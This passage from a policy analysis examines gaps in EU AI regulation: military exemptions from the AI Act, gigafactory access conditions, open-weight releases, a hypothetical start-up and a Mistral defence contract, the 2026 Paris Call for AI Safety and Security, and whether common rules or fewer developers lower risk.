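The tender nevertheless allows gigafactories to host defence-related research with extra security, although the sites do not have to handle classified information. EuroHPC JU (2025) had already listed defence among the sectors that the smaller AI Factories serve. The EU could therefore pay for computing time that a developer uses to build a military system that the EU's AI law does not cover.

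Companies can avoid the gigafactory conditions by training on their own chips or abroad. They still have to follow the AI Act if they offer the model in the EU. A company that trains a model abroad and never offers it in the EU largely avoids both.

Published weights are another gap, because the Commission can order a developer to stop distributing a model but cannot delete the copies that others have downloaded. Anyone with a copy can also remove its safeguards. Mistral delayed publishing Large 4's weights for three weeks of outside testing, which was the last time a test could have kept the model from spreading.

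### A start-up and a defence contract

Suppose a German start-up receives 2 million of the EU's chip-hours at a gigafactory, as much as each winner of the EU's first AI competition would have received from an equal split. It could perform 1.5 to 2.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the threshold. The start-up must pass the site's security screening and follow the Board's access conditions. If it sells a general-purpose model, it has the basic duties under the AI Act, but only the copyright and training-data duties remain if it releases the model as free and open source.

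The start-up might instead adapt Large 4. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Large 4, that threshold would be 3 to 7 × 10^24 operations, which is more compute than the start-up has. The start-up could therefore change the model's behaviour considerably without taking on those duties.

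Now suppose that Mistral trains a model at its site near Paris for the French armed forces ministry. No gigafactory condition applies. The AI Act's effect depends on what Mistral sells:

- If the ministry gets an adapted version of a model that Mistral also sells to businesses, the commercial model stays under the Act and the military system does not.
- If Mistral builds the model only for the ministry, the Act very probably does not apply at all.

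| Rule | Start-up on EU hours | Mistral's defence-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Gigafactory screening and access conditions | Yes | No |
| AI Act's basic duties | Yes, with open-source exceptions | Very probably not |
| AI Act's duties above 10^25 operations | No, unless the Commission adds the model | Very probably not |
| National defence rules and contracts | Only if it does defence work | Yes |
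| Who can stop the project most easily | EuroHPC, by ending its free hours | The ministry or Mistral |

The start-up has the smaller model and more EU rules to follow. For the defence model, France decides what is safe enough. Mistral, which claims no say over how the ministry uses its tools, is unlikely to add limits of its own.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a political declaration by governments and companies. France, Mistral and Cohere signed it. Germany did not appear among the signatories that day or the next.

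The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, and is open to others. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the total to nine countries. Black Forest Labs, the German developer of image models, and Domyn, which leads the EUROPA consortium, also signed.

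Germany's absence is weak evidence that it opposes the aims. MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026) reports that France and Germany had announced closer cooperation on AI safety and development in July. Germany may also have joined since 10 November.

Developers that signed the declaration have promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks and, "where appropriate", to support independent testing. They have also promised to be able to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. This goes further than the AI Act, whose duties mostly depend on a company offering its model to others. The declaration also has no military exception, so its wording covers Mistral's defence work. But if the ministry runs the finished model on its own servers, Mistral no longer controls it and the shutdown promise has little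 effect.

The declaration sets no common limits on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Published versions differ on whether checking compliance is urgent. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification" among the results that signatories want quickly, but the Canadian version omits the word. If nobody checks compliance, a signatory could break its promises without the others finding out.

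### Common rules or fewer developers?

In Gan's model, putting three racing laboratories under a common rule lowers the risk of catastrophe far more than removing one of them does. If this is even roughly right, persuading existing developers to follow common limits would do far more good than preventing one more European company from reaching the frontier.

Some people in the industry want both common rules and more developers. After a G7 meeting on AI, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said participants agreed "we need something" on governance, according to SecurityWeek. He also said democracies should produce both the most capable AI and the second most capable. Since the United States already leads, that would mean at least one strong developer in another democracy.

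Gan's result assumes everyone obeys, which weakens the argument for common rules. Each developer has its own weights, chips and staff, so it can resume training if it chooses to break the rules. Governments may want their own developer for that reason. Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) quotes a warning that countries without advanced models or the hardware to train them must choose between "dependence and weakness". A government that believes this will be reluctant to accept limits that its rivals might ignore.

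How easily a developer can leave depends on which rules it wants to escape. Breaking the Paris Call would somewhat damage its reputation. Losing computing time at the gigafactories would hurt a start-up, but not Mistral. Escaping the AI Act would mean giving up the EU market, which Mistral could hardly do without. European developers of civilian models are therefore probably easier to hold to common rules than American ones, which can earn more of their money outside the EU.

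Governments can avoid the rules more easily because they can order a military model without leaving the AI Act. France can already place such an order with Mistral. Germany's planned special rights in Cohere seem to concern jobs and investment, so they probably would not let the German government order one against the wishes of the company's management in Toronto. A German frontier developer would give Germany the same option as France.

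The number of developers therefore matters most in military AI, where the EU's common rules do not apply. Member states could close this gap with a separate agreement on testing and limiting military models. But a government with its own developer would have more to give up by signing than one without, and each such government would add another set of secret projects for inspectors to check.
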